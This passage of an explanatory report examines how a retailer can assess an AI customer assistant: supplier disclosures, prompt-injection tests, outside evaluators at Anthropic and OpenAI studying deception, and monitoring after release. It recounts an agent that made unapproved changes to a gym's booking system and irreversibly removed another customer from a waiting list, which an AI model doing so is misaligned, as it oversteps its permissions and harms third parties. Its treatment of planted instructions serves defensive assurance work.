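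The pilot led to draft voluntary guidelines for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the guidelines began with four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. The retailer's list already includes all of these except undesirable content. A permanent successor to the pilot, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and continues to match deployers with testers. A scheme like this could provide skills that the retailer's own staff lack, but those staff would still have to explain the returns policy to the testers and tell them which mistakes matter.

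### What a buyer can learn from its supplier

The retailer rents its model, so it can see only part of how the model was built and tested, and the supplier decides what goes into the system card. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had the final say over which parts of outside evaluators' reports appeared in its system cards. Evaluators could freely publish the results of independent tests on a released model, but findings from red teaming before release were confidential or needed approval. A favourable quotation from an outside evaluator in a system card is therefore weaker evidence than a report the evaluator published independently.

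Some suppliers also describe finished applications. Microsoft has published 20 cards for applications and platforms since January 2026, covering their capabilities, limitations and safety features, and the steps customers should take themselves. Such a card is closer to what the retailer needs, as long as the retailer doesn't change the application much.

A contract can require the supplier to pass on information later, but it can't show how a model behaves. The table shows how the work is divided for the retailer.

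| Subject | What the supplier can provide | What the retailer must test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attack success rates, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in use | Instructions planted in its own letters, with its email tool connected |
| False answers | Scores on general tests of recall and faithfulness | Refund questions, checked against the current policy |
| Leaks | Memorisation results, and a promise not to train on customers' data | Whether one customer can obtain another's details |
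| Updates | Advance notice, and time to stay on the old version | The same cases on the new version, before switching |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of serious failures elsewhere | Whether staff can turn off the email tool quickly |

A small retailer may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If those terms let the supplier change the model without notice, the retailer can still run a short set of tests every day and look for sudden differences in the results.

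Microsoft faces the same problem when it buys AI from others. Its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, used to cover only what the company develops. The latest version has a separate chapter on outside applications that Microsoft deploys for its own staff or for the public.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk nearly always remains after testing, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. At Microsoft, central reviewers check before release that a team has dealt with its product's risks. Each product group has specialists who help it apply the rules, and each division has leaders who answer to a corporate vice president. The vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which holds oversight meetings every quarter and is led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

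The retailer needs something much simpler. It could name the head of customer service as the owner of the risk of false answers, because that person can pay for mistakes and delay the launch. The tester would be a poor choice because they can do neither. The owner should record the decision in specific terms. For example, the owner might accept that up to 1% of refund answers may be false, because the company will honour any return period the assistant invents, but refuse to connect the email tool until a test shows that it writes only to the address on the customer's account. The record should also identify the version tested, because the owner has accepted the risk of that version only.

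Microsoft's total of 2,500 reviews measures activity, but the number of products that reviewers delayed, changed or refused would be better evidence that an owner sometimes says no.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of the most capable models have begun to give a few outsiders more access than any customer gets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates such models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

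Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement with Anthropic. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Under the new agreement, described by Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

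*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

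Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust that METR weighed them well. Greater access probably makes this problem worse. Jurkovic and colleagues saw one document and had nothing redacted, while the later team saw far more material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and judge how well they work. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides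 whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models. If OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so publicly. The full version of the report goes to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

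*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot by Apollo Research, in which six people will investigate for four months whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to control them. Apollo Research, too, secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked assessors in September to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers often accept a similar delay, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

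Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an evaluator has missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

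These evaluators mostly study dangers that have little to do with handling refunds, and nobody in these programmes will check whether the retailer's assistant leaks customers' letters. Their work could still help the retailer indirectly. For example, if Transluce finds that OpenAI's internal tests miss deceptive behaviour, buyers will have less reason to rely on OpenAI's own account of its models.

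### Why assessment continues after release

The retailer's test results start to go out of date at launch. Suppliers replace models, and a replacement can be worse in some respects. For example, GPT-6 Luna may be more vulnerable to indirect prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Luna.

A new tool can increase the harm an attack could do, even if the model stays the same. If the retailer lets the assistant pay refunds directly, a planted instruction that could once have produced a misleading email might now move money. The attack success rate from the old test would have been measured on a system without the refund tool.

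New data can also invalidate the tests. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, a test still based on the 30-day period will fail a correct answer and pass an outdated one.

People may also use a product in ways its developers didn't emphasise. Microsoft analysed anonymised use of its Copilot assistant and found that health questions dominated on mobile phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations concerned the user's own symptoms. It could measure this demand only by looking at what users asked. The company has since adopted a policy on sensitive interactions, with measures against emotional dependence and extra protection for young people.

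#### Gaps in monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) describes the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) published it in March for CAISI, NIST's AI centre, drawing on practitioner workshops and a review of research. According to a summary by the vendor Airia, *NIST AI 800-4* (2026), more than 200 experts took part in three workshops, and the review covered 87 papers. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the agency considers the field fragmented despite growing demand.

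Some basic questions about monitoring remain open, including how often organisations should do it, whether the amount should depend on the level of risk or the type of use, how it relates to auditing, and how to combine automated checks with human ones (NIST, 2026).

The retailer's case shows why the last question is hard. Suppose the assistant leaks something in 0.1% of its 20,000 conversations a month, and staff read 100 randomly chosen conversations each week. Each week's sample has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of containing a leak, so staff would need between ten and eleven weeks on average to see the first one. By then the assistant would have leaked about 48 times. Software could check every conversation, but if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to sort through about 200 false alarms a month to find 20 real leaks.

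Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. To look for leaks, the retailer has to keep and read its customers' conversations, some of which will mention their health. Its DPIA needs to cover those records too.

#### The gym booking

An incident in Australia shows a failure that ordinary monitoring could miss. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) recounts the incident, which ABC News reported on 10 August. A person asked an AI agent to book gym classes. The agent made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

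The agent did what the user had asked, but a customer who had not chosen to use an agent lost a place. A test that only checked whether the agent booked the class would have counted this as a success. The article doesn't describe a hostile instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, used the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the person intended.

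The agency repeated the Five Eyes advice to users and stressed human approval for actions that involve other people's services. It also advised businesses in the gym's position to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, and therefore to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. The retailer therefore also has to assess the risk that a customer's own agent could discover that the website accepts a return after the deadline if the request arrives in an unusual form.

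Approval and logging could reduce such harm. Microsoft now offers tools that give each agent an identity, restrict what it may do and let an administrator block it. Its Copilot Cowork product also asks the user for approval before taking sensitive actions. A request such as "Remove this person from the waiting list?" would have given the gym user a chance to refuse. But Microsoft's red team found that such requests do not reliably prevent harmful actions.

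### When something goes wrong

Microsoft formalised incident response procedures for 13 topics in 2025, involving several parts of the company. It also publishes severity levels for common AI security flaws and harmful content, so that people who receive a report can judge its urgency. Microsoft uses lessons from incidents to improve its policies and safeguards.

Suppose one of the retailer's customers reports an email that contains someone else's complaint. Staff would first disconnect the email tool, which they can do without shutting down the whole assistant. They would then save the context and the tool requests, because the same question might not produce the same answer again. They could use these records to work out whether the cause was a hostile letter, a permission error or the model's wording, and to search for other customers affected by the same fault.

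The repair depends on what caused the failure. The retailer can correct a permission error in code and confirm the correction with a single test. If the model followed a planted instruction, staff should add the letter to their test set and write new test letters too. The owner of the risk then has to decide again whether to accept what remains. Otherwise, the old approval will still cover a system that has failed in a way the owner didn't expect.

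### How many organisations do this?

Surveys can show how common policies and controls are, though many come from companies that sell the controls. The security vendor BlackFog published one such survey on 4 November 2026. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI* (Coker, 2026) summarises the answers from security leaders but does not give the sample size.

| Answer | Share of security leaders |
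|---|---|
| Their organisation has a policy on using AI | 98% |
| Comprehensive technical controls support the policy | 56% |
| They can block or restrict unapproved AI tools | 54% |
| They can produce a record of the types of data that left through AI tools | 48% |
| AI agents acting for employees fall outside existing controls | 56% |
| An AI tool has exposed sensitive data at their organisation | 47% |

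Almost every organisation had a written policy, but far fewer could enforce it. Approving a tool didn't prevent exposures either, as 77% of them involved approved tools. The survey concerns employees' use of AI tools, so it covers data going into those tools as well as leaks through their outputs. It doesn't show how many companies test a product like the retailer's assistant before release.

One result is weak evidence that controls make a difference. Among the 39% who said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, only 27% had comprehensive controls. If both questions measured the same thing, the overall share of 56% implies that about 75% of the other respondents had them. However, this links controls to leaders' confidence, not to how much harm occurred, and leaders who feel in control may also describe their controls more generously.

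### Do these processes reduce harm?

Evidence that organisations have a process is much easier to find than evidence that the process works. Microsoft's reviews, the pairings in Singapore and the policies in BlackFog's survey show only that processes exist. A company can complete thousands of reviews without reducing the harm its products do.

BlackFog's figures don't show whether having a policy reduces exposures. Nearly half the security leaders reported an exposure even though almost all had a policy, so a policy is not enough to prevent one. But only 2% lacked a policy, which is too few for a useful comparison, and there might have been more exposures without those policies.

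The evidence for individual safeguards is better, since several of them reduced how often planted instructions succeeded in the injection tests. But those tests can't show how many customers the safeguards protected from harm, because the number of real attacks is unknown.

To show that a whole process reduces harm, a company would need to count harmful events per conversation or transaction, detect them equally well before and after introducing the process, and compare similar products. Microsoft releases enough products to attempt this, but simply comparing closely reviewed products with the rest would be misleading. The riskiest products get the closest review, so they could still cause more incidents than the rest even if the reviews prevented many others. Microsoft could make a fairer comparison by introducing a new review step for some products earlier than for others of similar risk,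 then counting incidents in both groups.
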